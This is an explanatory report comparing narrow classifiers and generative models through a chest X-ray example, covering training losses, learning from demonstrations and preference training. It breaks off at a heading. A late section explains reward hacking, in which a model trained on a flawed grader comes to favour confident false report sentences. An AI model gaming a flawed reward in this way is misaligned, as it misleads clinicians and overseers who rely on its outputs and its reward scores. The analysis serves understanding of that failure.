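# Narrow AI systems and generative models: how their training, outputs and evaluation differ

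## What is a narrow system, and what is a generative model?

A narrow AI system performs one task and returns its result in a fixed form, such as a category, a number, or a yes or no. A generative model produces new content, most often text or images, and its user would accept many different outputs for most requests. Both learn from examples, and a hospital may run both on the same X-ray. But developers train them toward different goals, and their outputs have to be checked differently, which affects how much a safety test can establish about either.

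*Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, distinguishes models by purpose. Non-generative models primarily find patterns to make accurate predictions, while generative models create new data resembling the data they learned from. By August 2026, the agency was defining generative models as those that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate "derived synthetic content" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

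### One X-ray, two systems

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray it can show up as a thin line at the lung's edge with no lung markings beyond it.

Suppose a hospital has software that takes a chest X-ray and answers yes or no to whether it shows a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The closest real product is probably Riverain Technologies' ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax, which deals only with that condition. The FDA cleared it in March 2022, allowing it onto the market as equivalent to an existing product (FDA, 2022). A more recent product, CXRDetectAI, has a fuller public record. The FDA cleared it in July 2026 to flag pneumothorax or pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung (FDA, 2026). It takes an adult's frontal X-ray directly from the hospital's image archive and tags it "critical" or "routine" to help specialists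 decide which films to open first. The software doesn't mark the image, and a specialist still makes the diagnosis.

The software can make a mistake by missing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or by raising an alarm over a lung that has not collapsed. Anyone with the correct answers could count both kinds of mistake. In the manufacturer's test on 839 X-rays, the published rates work out to about five misses and 21 false alarms.

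Other software drafts the whole radiology report from the same film. Aidoc (2026), a company that sells AI tools to hospitals, says its product First Read analyses chest X-rays and produces preliminary report text, leaving final approval to a clinician. The FDA gave First Read its Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026, three months after giving one to a similar product, Cognita Chest X-Ray. The designation eases development and review, but it is not clearance for sale (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

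A report drafter produces a page of notes or prose. A sample report in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) goes through the chest region by region, from a tube at the base of the right lung to the bones, and ends with an "impression" of three points: a small collapsed lung on the right, a small right-sided pleural effusion with a cloudy patch in the lung, and an enlarged heart. The yes/no software would report only that a lung had collapsed, without "small" or "right".

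A report can therefore go wrong in many more ways. It may include a finding that is not on the film, omit one that is, put a real finding on the wrong side, or get its size wrong. A plausible but false statement from a generative model is usually called a hallucination. *RadMatch* (2026) grades drafted reports by matching their findings with those in a radiologist's report, and it separates unsupported claims from omissions.

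Some differences between two reports may reflect style rather than error. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) compares a long and a short version of the same report. The long version describes the lung volumes and blood vessels as normal and notes the absence of nodules, while the short version includes only the points most likely to affect treatment. Some radiologists write the long kind and others the short. A report can even omit whether the patient has a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Eyes on the Image* (2025) reproduces a radiologist's report on a feverish patient with cirrhosis whose doctor wanted to know about pneumonia. The report doesn't mention pneumothorax, and a reader would presumably infer that there was none.

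*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) prints several reports on a single film. The senior radiologists recorded bronchitis and a tortuous (winding) aorta. The AI system's draft included both, and added calcium deposits in the aorta and minor inflammation in the lungs. A junior radiologist described the lungs as clear. Someone would have to check the film, not just compare the reports, to tell whether the calcium deposits are an error or a detail the senior radiologists thought not worth reporting. An input's acceptable set is all the outputs that would count as good for it. The set for the question "collapsed lung?" has one member, but the set for a report is too large to list.

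### The basic vocabulary

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training.

Training data are the examples that this procedure works through. Test data are examples that developers hold back, so that a good result cannot come from memorising the answers. CXRDetectAI's manufacturer tested it on X-rays independent of the training set. *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax* (2022), a copy of the regulatory record by the consultancy Innolitics, likewise lists archived images from two medical centres as an independent test set for ClearRead.

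A label is the answer recorded as correct for one example, for instance that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Ground truth is a broader term for whatever testers check an output against, usually a label or an expert judgement. Three board-certified radiologists supplied the ground truth for CXRDetectAI.

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and textbook writer, gives the example of a spam filter that returns one score for "spam" and one for "not spam", then picks the class with the larger score. A scorer returns a single number, such as a 0.83 risk that the lung in an X-ray has collapsed. Developers can turn a scorer into a classifier by adding a cutoff, so that every X-ray scoring above 0.5, for example, counts as a yes.

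A language model is a generative model for text. It works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes the text so far (and, for a report drafter, the image) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form a probability distribution. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the report ends. The probability of a whole report is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image and the tokens before it.

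Suppose a model is drafting a report on the film behind the sample report with the small collapsed lung, and has written "Small right". If each word is one token, the model might give "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.6, "pleural" 0.3 and "rib" 0.1 (these figures are invented). Both "pneumothorax" and "pleural", as in "pleural effusion", lead to true statements about this film. "Rib", as in "rib fracture", leads to a false one, since the bones are normal. About one draft in ten would continue with "rib".

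Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the figures to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the rib fracture rare. A temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which nearly doubles the fracture's chance. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

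Because a generative model samples its output, it can produce different reports from the same film on different runs. Raschka notes that a classifier normally returns the same label each time for the same input. The FDA calls such a model "locked" if it also does not change with use.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and is penalized when it gives a low probability to the token that actually follows. In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations, people's preferences or checked results, which makes some outputs more likely than others. A foundation model is one that has learned from broad data in this way and that other developers can adapt to particular products.

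Developers of most image generators add random noise to existing pictures and train a model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, usually guided by a written description.

### Range of tasks and form of output

"Narrow" and "generative" describe different properties of a system, though people often treat them as opposites. Whether a system is narrow or general-purpose depends on how many kinds of task it can do, while whether it classifies or generates depends on the form of its output, and systems exist with all four combinations.

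CXRDetectAI is a narrow system that classifies chest X-rays. First Read is also narrow, since it only turns chest X-rays into report text, but it is generative. Aidoc says it built First Read on a broader foundation model, so a narrow product may use a much broader model. A general-purpose chatbot also generates text, and its language model can translate a letter, summarise an article or answer a question about either.

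A general-purpose model can also be used to classify. When someone asks it whether the lung in an X-ray has collapsed, yes or no, it does the classifier's job. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), researchers prompt a text-generating model to mark each of twelve findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), as present or absent. They instruct it to count anything doubtful as absent and to add no commentary, and they set the temperature to zero. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) includes a similar prompt for a language model to list the diseases and give the status of each, using written findings instead of images.

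Evaluators can score such answers much as they would score a classifier's, and Raschka says the same of multiple-choice questions and exact numerical answers. But a two-class classifier is built so that it can return only one of its two classes, whereas a language model told to answer yes or no could still produce "possibly", or a paragraph, unless its developers block every other token.

Legal definitions sometimes combine the two distinctions. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text, so the ability to generate is part of the test for generality. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations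 for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that a model below the threshold may still qualify, and one above it may not, depending on "significant generality", a phrase the Commission leaves undefined. A model with a defined task, such as weather modelling, would probably not qualify.

Statisticians also use "generative model" in an older sense, for a model of the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) of inputs *x* and labels *y*. A discriminative model covers only *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the input. A generative model in the older sense may be used only to classify, as some early spam filters were. Here the term has its newer meaning, a model that produces new content by sampling.

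The rest of this report contrasts narrow systems that have a fixed form of output, mostly classifiers and scorers, with generative models whose output is open-ended. The difference is partly one of degree. A system's output space is the set of all outputs it could produce. For the question "collapsed lung?", that set has two members. A checklist of twelve findings, each present or absent, allows 2¹², or 4,096, answers. The template in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* fixes eight headings for the findings but leaves the wording under each one free, and an ordinary report may not even have the headings.

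Narrowness comes in degrees as well. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes cleared software that detects and locates lung nodules, pneumothorax and several other abnormalities, and that its developers derived from a foundation model. One of the ten models in the *RadMatch* comparison, EVLF-FM, sits awkwardly between the two kinds. Its developers trained it to classify images, answer questions about them and locate things in them, and when evaluators asked it for a film's findings it produced a sentence or two. The two X-ray systems of the running example stand well apart on this range:

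| | Yes/no software | Report drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | X-rays, each with a label: collapsed lung or not | X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, often after pretraining on broader data |
| Output | One of two answers | Free text, which can vary between runs |
| Test | Compare each answer with the radiologists' label and count the matches | Compare the findings with a radiologist's report, or ask radiologists to grade the draft |
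| Typical failure | A missed collapse or a false alarm | A finding that is not on the film, or one left out |

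## What does each learn from its training data?

The yes/no software and the report drafter can learn from the same loss, a number that is small when the model gave a high probability to the recorded answer. The label for "collapsed lung?" is normally the only right answer, but a radiologist's sentence about the same X-ray is one of many acceptable sentences. The loss is calculated only from the sentence that was recorded.

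### Average loss on labelled examples

In supervised learning, developers train a model on labelled examples. A loss function gives each example a penalty that depends on the model's output and the label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The risk is the average loss over all the cases the model could ever be given. Nobody can compute that, so developers minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the examples they have. The two will be close only if the training examples resemble the cases the model is later given.

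The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. For *N* films *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe this as the standard method for training classifiers.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the software gives that label a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is 0.01, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. If the software gives the right label a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, so one confident mistake can add more loss than hundreds of confident correct answers.

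MIT's course notes *Discriminative vs Generative Classification* derive the formula from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded data most probable. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of their separate probabilities. For two films with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.99, the product is 0.79. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum of losses, 0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23, so maximizing the product is the same as minimizing the sum.

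### The next token as a label

Pretraining a language model uses the same loss. At each position in a text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is classification, with the vocabulary as the list of classes. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, write out both losses for text models. The classifier's loss has one term for each document, and the next-token loss has one for each token. A report of 150 tokens is therefore 150 classification problems. Each token serves as the label for the text before it, so nobody has to add labels.

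In the earlier example, the drafter had written "Small right" and gave "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.6 and "pleural" 0.3. The loss is 0.51 if the radiologist's report continued with "pneumothorax" and 1.20 if it continued with "pleural". Both words lead to true statements about the film, and the model's prediction was the same, so the extra 0.69 reflects only which finding the radiologist mentioned first.

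Suppose that at some point in a report three continuations are all good, and that radiologists use them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The model with the lowest average loss is the one that gives them exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is

−(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. This number is the entropy of the radiologists' distribution. More data or a larger model cannot bring the loss below it, and any other set of probabilities raises it:

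| Model | Probabilities of the three good continuations | Probability of a false one | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the radiologists | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Wrong one time in twenty | 0.38, 0.285, 0.285 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| Mostly uses the first | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Always uses the first | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The second model writes something false in one draft out of twenty, but it has a lower loss than the last two models, which never write anything false. The last model's loss is infinite because it gave no probability to phrases that radiologists use 60% of the time. A model lowers its loss by matching a distribution, so being correct helps only as far as the distribution is correct. If one in ten training reports on films like the one above mentioned a rib fracture by mistake, the best-scoring model would give "rib" a probability of 0.1.

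If the film fully determines the label, the classifier's loss can approach zero. Real labels are less consistent. If radiologists labelled ninety of a hundred nearly identical faint films "collapsed" and ten "not", the lowest possible average loss on those films would be about 0.33 nats. That minimum comes from doubt about which label is right, and the software can still pick the likelier one. The drafter's minimum of 1.09 nats would remain even if every radiologist agreed about everything on the film.

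### Learning what the inputs look like

In the older statistical sense, a "generative" classifier models its inputs, while a discriminative classifier does not. The generative classifier models what the films of each class look like, *p*(*x* | *y*), and how common each class is, *p*(*y*). To classify a new film, it multiplies the two for each class and picks the class with the larger product, which is Bayes' rule without its constant denominator. According to the MIT notes, it can also produce new examples, whereas a discriminative classifier learns only the boundary between the classes.

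Modelling whole films seems like more work than a yes-or-no answer requires. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised solving a problem directly rather than solving a more general problem first. By 2001, most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) tested that preference on a matched pair of simple methods.

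Logistic regression, the discriminative method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Naive Bayes, the generative method, counts how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies the frequencies as if the features were independent within a class, which they seldom are. For example, the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung and the absence of markings beyond it tend to appear together, but naive Bayes would count them as separate evidence of the collapse. Logistic regression can compensate for such redundancy through its weights, according to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. If the features are independent within each class, the two methods arrive at the same classifier given unlimited data.

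Logistic regression and naive Bayes both separate classes with a linear boundary. Ng and Jordan show that, as training data grows, logistic regression approaches the best such boundary, while naive Bayes approaches the one implied by its independence assumption. With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can get near its own limit with far less data. For *n* features, logistic regression needs on the order of *n* examples, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log *n*. Each naive Bayes parameter is a simple frequency, and the chance that a frequency is far off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples can cover many more features. This result depends mainly on a good share of the features carrying information about the class and on few cases falling near the boundary.

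They then ran both methods on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. Naive Bayes tended to do better with little training data, but logistic regression tended to catch up and often overtake it as the training data grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets that were probably too small.

The speed seems to come from the crude independence assumption as much as from modelling the inputs. In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with a generative method that estimates how all the features vary together, and he found a much smaller advantage for the generative method than Ng and Jordan did. Ng and Jordan explain that Efron's method needs about as many examples as features before its estimates are usable. Xue and Titterington challenged Ng and Jordan's pattern in 2008. Kasa and colleagues,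 who note that challenge, retested the pattern on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, and found that it does not hold for every model size. They trained five kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets, in 2,835 runs. The smallest models, with a single layer, showed no crossover, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving as the data grew. With twelve layers, two of the generative kinds did better than the discriminative one when data were scarce.

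Recent work suggests that modelling the inputs also helps a classifier avoid shortcuts. Suppose many of the training X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. A discriminative classifier could get most of the labels right by detecting the tube. This is shortcut learning, and it fails on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the loss. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most examples, the loss on those examples is close to zero, so training does little to push the model towards the real signs of disease. A generative classifier has to model the whole X-ray, so its loss keeps pushing it to learn the other features too.

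For images, they trained a noise-removing generator of the kind described earlier, with the class as an extra input. To classify a picture, the software adds noise to it many times, has the model remove the noise under each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest error. One of their five tests used microscope slides of tissue. The training slides came from three hospitals, and the slides used to test the shift came from a fourth. A standard classifier scored 95.2% on slides like those in training and 78.3% on slides from the new hospital. The generative classifier scored 98.3% and 90.8%. The results on this dataset were noisy, but the generative classifier also had the best score under the shifted conditions in the other four tests.

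The generative method did not always do better on familiar data. On a set of online comments that the models had to sort by toxicity, overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, while accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%. Li and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could add noise to the genuine feature. With enough noise, the generative method did worse on both familiar and shifted data. The method is also very slow to run, which they say makes it impractical at present, especially for images.

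These results do not carry over to the report drafter, even though it is a generative model in the newer sense. A drafter learns *p*(report | film). Because it models the report and not the film, it is discriminative with respect to the image in the older sense, and it could use the chest drain as a shortcut just as the classifier could. Li and colleagues make the same observation about code completion and reasoning tasks, where models generate an answer given a context. In one of their tests on the comments, they had a model learn to predict the words of each comment before its label. This did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 35.4% with the word prediction and 35.7% without it. The same network reached 61.4% when it predicted the words *given* the label.

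### Demonstrations when many answers are right

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text as its sources did, which is not the same as answering a request. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, such as films paired with reports by senior radiologists. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, again uses cross-entropy loss, now on pairs of requests and good answers. Developers usually want one good report for each film, so the model doesn't need to reproduce how often each radiologist chose each phrase.

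Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, turn this into a mathematical problem. Each question *x* has a set of correct answers, which may be enormous. A reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) equals one if answer *y* is correct and zero if not. The learner never sees *r*. It sees *m* questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, and has to do almost as well as the demonstrator on new questions. Its score is simply the share of new questions that it answers correctly, so any correct answer will do, including one that the demonstrator would never have given. (The general version allows partial credit and imperfect demonstrators.)

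No learner can manage this without some prior assumption, and the paper compares two:

- Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the demonstrator's own habits, meaning the exact probability of each answer to each question, belong to a known and limited set of possibilities. The rule for what counts as correct can be anything.
- Under the reward-class assumption, the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known and limited set, and the demonstrator can have any habits at all.

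The second assumption is weaker when the demonstrator is always right, because a huge number of habits can fit the same rule of correctness. Suppose ten films have three acceptable reports each. For each film, a radiologist who always writes acceptable reports might use one of the three, alternate evenly between two, or use all three equally, which gives seven possible habits. Over ten films that makes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations, and uneven preferences would add infinitely many more.

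Maximum likelihood works well under the demonstrator-class assumption because the model learns to approximate the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers. If the demonstrator is always right, a close copy is nearly always right too, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to log |Π| / *m*, where |Π| is the number of candidate habits. Under the reward-class assumption, such close imitation may be impossible. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, a model scores perfectly without training, but no number of demonstrations could show which answers the demonstrator would give to new questions.

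The paper gives two small cases in which maximum likelihood fails. In the first, every film has a short report and a long one, and there are two candidate rules. Rule A accepts only the short report, while rule B accepts both. Rule A is correct, so all the demonstrations are short, but they also fit rule B. There are 2,000 equally common films and 100 demonstrations. One possible model writes the short report for every film in the demonstrations and the long report for all the others. It assigns a probability of one to each demonstrated report, so it achieves the highest possible likelihood, but it is correct on at most 100 of the 2,000 films, or 5%.

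Another model, which writes short reports for every film, has the same likelihood and is always correct. Joshi and colleagues therefore prove only that *some* of the models with maximum likelihood fail here. Because the likelihoods are equal, any preference for the correct model has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's design or pretraining. A real network would probably keep writing short reports for new films, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

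The natural repair is to allow just one model for each rule, which spreads its probability evenly over all the answers the rule accepts. The second case shows how this can fail with a single question. Rule 1 accepts ten answers, rule 2 accepts eleven, and they share just one. Rule 2 is true, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. The model for rule 1 gives that answer a probability of 1/10, and the model for rule 2 gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the model for rule 1, which is correct one time in ten. More data strengthens the wrong choice, so after 100 demonstrations the likelihood for rule 1 is nearly 14,000 times that for rule 2.

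This failure is certain because only one model has the maximum likelihood, but it depends on the artificial restriction that neither candidate can repeat the demonstrated answer. A large language model could repeat it and would be right. The first case is closer to real developers' situation because it depends on questions that the training data do not cover.

In place of likelihood, Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that keeps a weight for every candidate rule. All the weights start at one, and for each question the learner does the following:

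1. It gives the answer that has the greatest total weight of rules accepting it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but is never told whether its own was correct.
3. It sets to zero the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstration.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer, and leaves the remaining weights alone.

In the first case above, both rules accept the short report and only rule B accepts the long one, so the learner writes short reports from the first film on. In the second, it gives the shared answer at once. In general, the learner chooses the answer with the greatest weight, so step 4 never adds more weight than step 3 removes, and the total never rises above its starting value, the number of rules. The true rule always accepts the demonstration, so its weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake.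 After *M* mistakes, that weight is 2 to the power *M*, which cannot exceed the total. With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner can therefore make at most ten mistakes, however many questions it faces. A plain majority vote, without the doubling, can make hundreds.

For a fixed training set of *m* correct demonstrations, this becomes a guarantee that, with high probability, the learner's shortfall is at most a constant times log |*R*| / *m*, where |*R*| is the number of candidate rules. Halving the shortfall takes about twice as many demonstrations, but it can take about four times as many if the demonstrator is imperfect. The bound does not depend on the number of possible answers or the number of acceptable ones, even though both are enormous for a task like report writing.

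The guarantee concerns how many demonstrations suffice and implies little about computing time. The learner has to store and update a weight for each rule. If the rules are the possible settings of a neural network, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which would make the method as written impractical. The proofs also apply only to finite sets of rules that include the true rule. Joshi and colleagues leave open which set would suit a real language model and whether an approximate version could replace ordinary fine-tuning. They apply Vapnik's advice here too, arguing against copying the demonstrator's distribution when the goal is only to give a good answer, and mention arguments that these two goals can conflict. In practice, developers usually add a further training stage based on people's preferences, which also provide information about bad answers.

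### Returning more than one answer

An imperfect demonstrator slows learning because the learner has to work out which of several answers is better. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that much of this slowdown disappears if the trained model may return several answers and is scored on the best one. Training still uses one demonstration per question.

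In their example, one question has two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time. A model that returns one answer, chosen at random with equal odds, will be right 50% of the time. To get within one percentage point of the demonstrator, it has to learn which answer the demonstrator favours, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations because the bias is so small. A model that returns two answers can give both, so it always includes the correct one without any training.

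In general, for a target shortfall of ε, a model that gives a single answer can require on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, while one that gives two or more requires on the order of 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator. At a shortfall of one percentage point, these are 10,000 and 100 demonstrations, ignoring the other factors in the bounds. Allowing *k* answers also divides the term for the number of candidate rules by log *k*, so going from two answers to sixteen cuts that term to a quarter. This second reduction can vanish if the model has to do well under every candidate rule at once, instead of under one fixed, unknown rule, but the larger reduction from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

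Both savings depend on counting only the best answer. A system that drafted two radiology reports, one with a collapsed lung and one without, would score perfectly on this measure, but the radiologist would still have to look at the film to decide which to sign.

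## How is a generative model shaped toward acceptable answers?

Preference training uses bad answers as well as good ones. People compare answers that the model produced, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate the need for this with a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to identify the misconception, but it should not state it as true in half of its answers on the subject, as an exact copy of human writing would. They add that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, a radiologist can usually choose between two draft reports faster than she can write one.

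### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They give this model a request, sample two or more answers, and ask people which they prefer. For the report drafter, they might show a radiologist two drafts for the same X-ray and record her choice.

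Developers then use the recorded choices to train a reward model, a scorer that rates answers to requests. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

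P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. The loss is the same cross-entropy that trains the yes/no software, with the radiologist's choice as the label. When the reward model scores draft A one point above draft B, the loss is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B.

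The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to the same request would not change the predictions. A reward of 1 means that an answer would usually be chosen over one with a reward of 0, not that it is correct. If radiologists split evenly between two good drafts, the scores that fit best are equal.

A reward model is therefore a narrow system, and its labels record what people preferred rather than what was true. A hurried radiologist may prefer a tidy draft that omits a finding, and the reward model will learn from that choice. Its mistakes then affect the generator, because developers train the generator to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The 2025 textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* warns that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can greatly affect what the generator learns.

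### Raising the reward with a penalty for change

In the next stage, developers repeatedly sample answers from the model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] is the average reward, π is the new model's distribution over answers and π_ref is the starting model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of new probability over old probability for each answer and averages this over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the price of moving away.

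Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the generator near them. The penalty also preserves variety, since the generator could otherwise give the single highest-scoring answer every time.

This problem has an exact solution. The best new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β):

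π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can add up all possible radiology reports to find *Z*, so in practice training only approaches this solution.

Suppose the drafter has just three possible sentences for the film with the small collapsed lung. The first two report the collapse correctly in different words, and the third denies it. Their old probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Each correct sentence has its probability multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39, while the false one is multiplied by 1. The products are 3.69, 2.22 and 0.2, which after rescaling become about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. The table compares this solution with three alternatives:

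| Probabilities of the three sentences | Average reward | KL from the start | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (no change) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.60, 0.36, 0.03 (the solution) | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 (never false) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always the first) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

At this β, removing the last 3% of false sentences would raise the penalty by more than it would raise the reward. A smaller β would shrink that share but never bring it to zero. The two correct sentences keep their original ratio of five to three because they have the same reward. With accurate rewards, the procedure makes bad answers rare without changing the balance among good ones.

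Now suppose that raters like familiar wording, which adds 0.5 to the reward of the first sentence. The probabilities become about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.02. The second sentence is still true and as good an answer as the first, but it now appears in fewer than one draft in five.

### Raters who favour familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this happens in real preference data. They call the preference for familiar text "typicality bias" and measure how typical a text is by the probability that a model gives it after pretraining alone. Their version of the reward is the true quality of an answer plus α times the logarithm of that probability. Substituting it into the solution above gives

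π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2, and two good answers whose probabilities start at a ratio of five to three end up at about 2.8 to one. Weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises γ to 6 and magnifies the same small bias to about 21 to one.

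To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When the difference in typicality between an answer and its counterpart rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on which pretrained model's probabilities were used to measure typicality.

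Five pretrained models were also tested on four preference datasets, one of which used GPT-4 as the rater. In every combination of model and dataset, the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time.

However, correctness is only part of quality. Typical text may also be clearer or better organised, and if people rated it higher for those reasons, some of the measured effect reflects good judgement instead of bias. The estimates of α are also based on the average log-probability per token, so they do not apply directly to a formula about whole answers. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

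### Gaining reward from the grader's mistakes

A preference for familiar wording costs variety. A mistake about truth can be worse. Suppose the reward model likes the confident tone of the false sentence and gives it a reward of 2 instead of 0, while the correct sentences still get 1. The solution then depends on β as follows:

| β | Share of false sentences if the grader is right | Share if the grader is wrong |
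|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 93% |

The false sentence began at 20%. Weakening the penalty makes the model more truthful if the grader is accurate, but worse if the grader is mistaken. Developers can see the average reward rise in both cases, so they can't tell from the reward alone whether the grader is accurate.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward through a flaw in its grader rather than through better answers. The model need not intend this. Training raises the probability of whichever sampled answers scored well, and over many samples some will probably score well because of the grader's mistakes.

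Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared average human judgements of answers to open-ended requests with the scores of six leading reward models, among other graders. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs. The scores agreed less with the human averages for answers that people had rated about equally good, and for answers on which people disagreed. According to the paper, reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and a generator trained on those scores will then overvalue some of them.

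Part of the first drop was to be expected. If the remaining answers have similar average ratings, there is less variation for any grader to match, so the correlation would fall even if the grader were as accurate as before. But in those same cases, the formula turns a small error in reward into a strong preference for one answer.

### Direct preference optimisation

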